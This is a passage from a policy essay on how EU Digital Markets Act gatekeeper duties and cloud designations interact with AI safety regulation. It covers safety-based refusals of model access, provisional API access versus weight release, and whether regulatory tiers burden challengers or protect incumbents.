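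A regulator could require the developer to publish its conditions for access and apply them to its own product teams. If the developer sells the same abilities to the public in its own product, its safety reason for refusing a rival looks weak. But the regulator would also have to compare safeguards, since the developer's product may block dangerous requests that a rival's would let through.

The DMA already has an exception of this kind for app stores. A gatekeeper that must open its operating system to other stores can take measures to protect the device's security, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Gatekeepers complain that interoperability creates security and privacy risks, and that regulators overestimate the demand for it. The Commission expects its planned guidance on data protection to help prevent gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments"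 to avoid their duties.

A gatekeeper that refuses access on safety grounds can be right in some cases and wrong in others. A competition regulator can judge whether a warning screen on a phone is excessive, but it is poorly equipped to judge whether access to a model would help someone build a weapon. The AI Office should therefore give a binding opinion, within a short deadline, whenever a gatekeeper cites catastrophic risk as a reason to refuse access.

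Access before the opinion arrives should depend on whether the developer can later revoke it. A developer can withdraw API access within minutes, so it could offer that access on provisional terms if the danger seems modest. It should withhold the weights until the AI Office has decided, because it cannot recall them once they are released.

Some apparent conflicts between safety and competition rules are not real. The Commission's Android proceedings, for example, concern giving rival AI services the same access to phone features that Google's own services, such as Gemini, have. An assistant that can read messages and operate apps could do a lot of damage if an attacker took control of it. The same is true of Gemini, so Google can protect users by applying one security test to every assistant, including its own.

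Duties that make it easier to switch providers can even make safety rules easier to enforce. If hospitals and banks that depend on a dangerous model could move their data and switch to another one in a few days, suspending the model would be much less disruptive and the threat of suspension would be more credible. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* welcomed the December designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and cited November's Microsoft outage as a reminder that businesses and governments need alternatives. They would also need alternatives if a regulator suspended a model they relied on.

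### Whether designation weakens incumbents or protects them

Supporters of asymmetric duties, which apply only to the largest companies, expect such duties to weaken incumbents. Sceptics think that designating a company gives it official standing and creates costs that only incumbents can afford.

Companies behave as if designation under the DMA were a burden rather than a privilege. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the cloud decision in court. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Companies rarely sue to get rid of an advantage, and Microsoft's complaint makes sense only if it thinks a competitor outside the tier is better off. Open Markets Institute Europe also wants Google Cloud investigated, but because it considers Google too powerful.

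The sceptics' point about costs does not fit the DMA well either. The Commission says the law imposes no compliance costs on companies that are not gatekeepers. This is true of its formal duties, though some respondents said that unclear rules make small companies spend significant resources to use their interoperability rights. However, using these rights is optional, so a company can decide that it isn't worth the money.

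A safety tier, unlike a competition tier, could strengthen the companies placed in it. Duties to open a platform to rivals take something away from a gatekeeper, such as data, fees or control over default settings. Safety duties leave a company's customers and data in place, and the company can show a successful audit to buyers such as hospitals or ministries. Cautious buyers might then treat membership of the tier as a mark of quality and avoid smaller developers. An AI law could reduce this effect by letting developers below the threshold volunteer for the same evaluations at a subsidised price.

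Asymmetric duties cost a challenger nothing until it reaches the threshold, so they burden growth more than entry. The size of the burden depends on where the threshold is set. A company that reaches the DMA's threshold of EUR 75 billion in market value can afford a compliance department. But a start-up can reach 10^25 FLOP with about USD 14 million of computing, and a testing programme that costs USD 20 million a year would then be a serious burden.

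A competition tier can offset part of that burden. The clouds of Amazon and Microsoft, from which independent laboratories rent much of their computing power, will soon have to comply with the DMA's duties on data transfer and switching. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. If easier switching lowered cloud prices by 2 percent, a laboratory that spends USD 1 billion a year on computing would save

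0.02 × 1 billion = USD 20 million,

enough to pay for the testing programme. Nobody yet knows whether prices will fall, and a laboratory with a long contract would have to wait until it expires.
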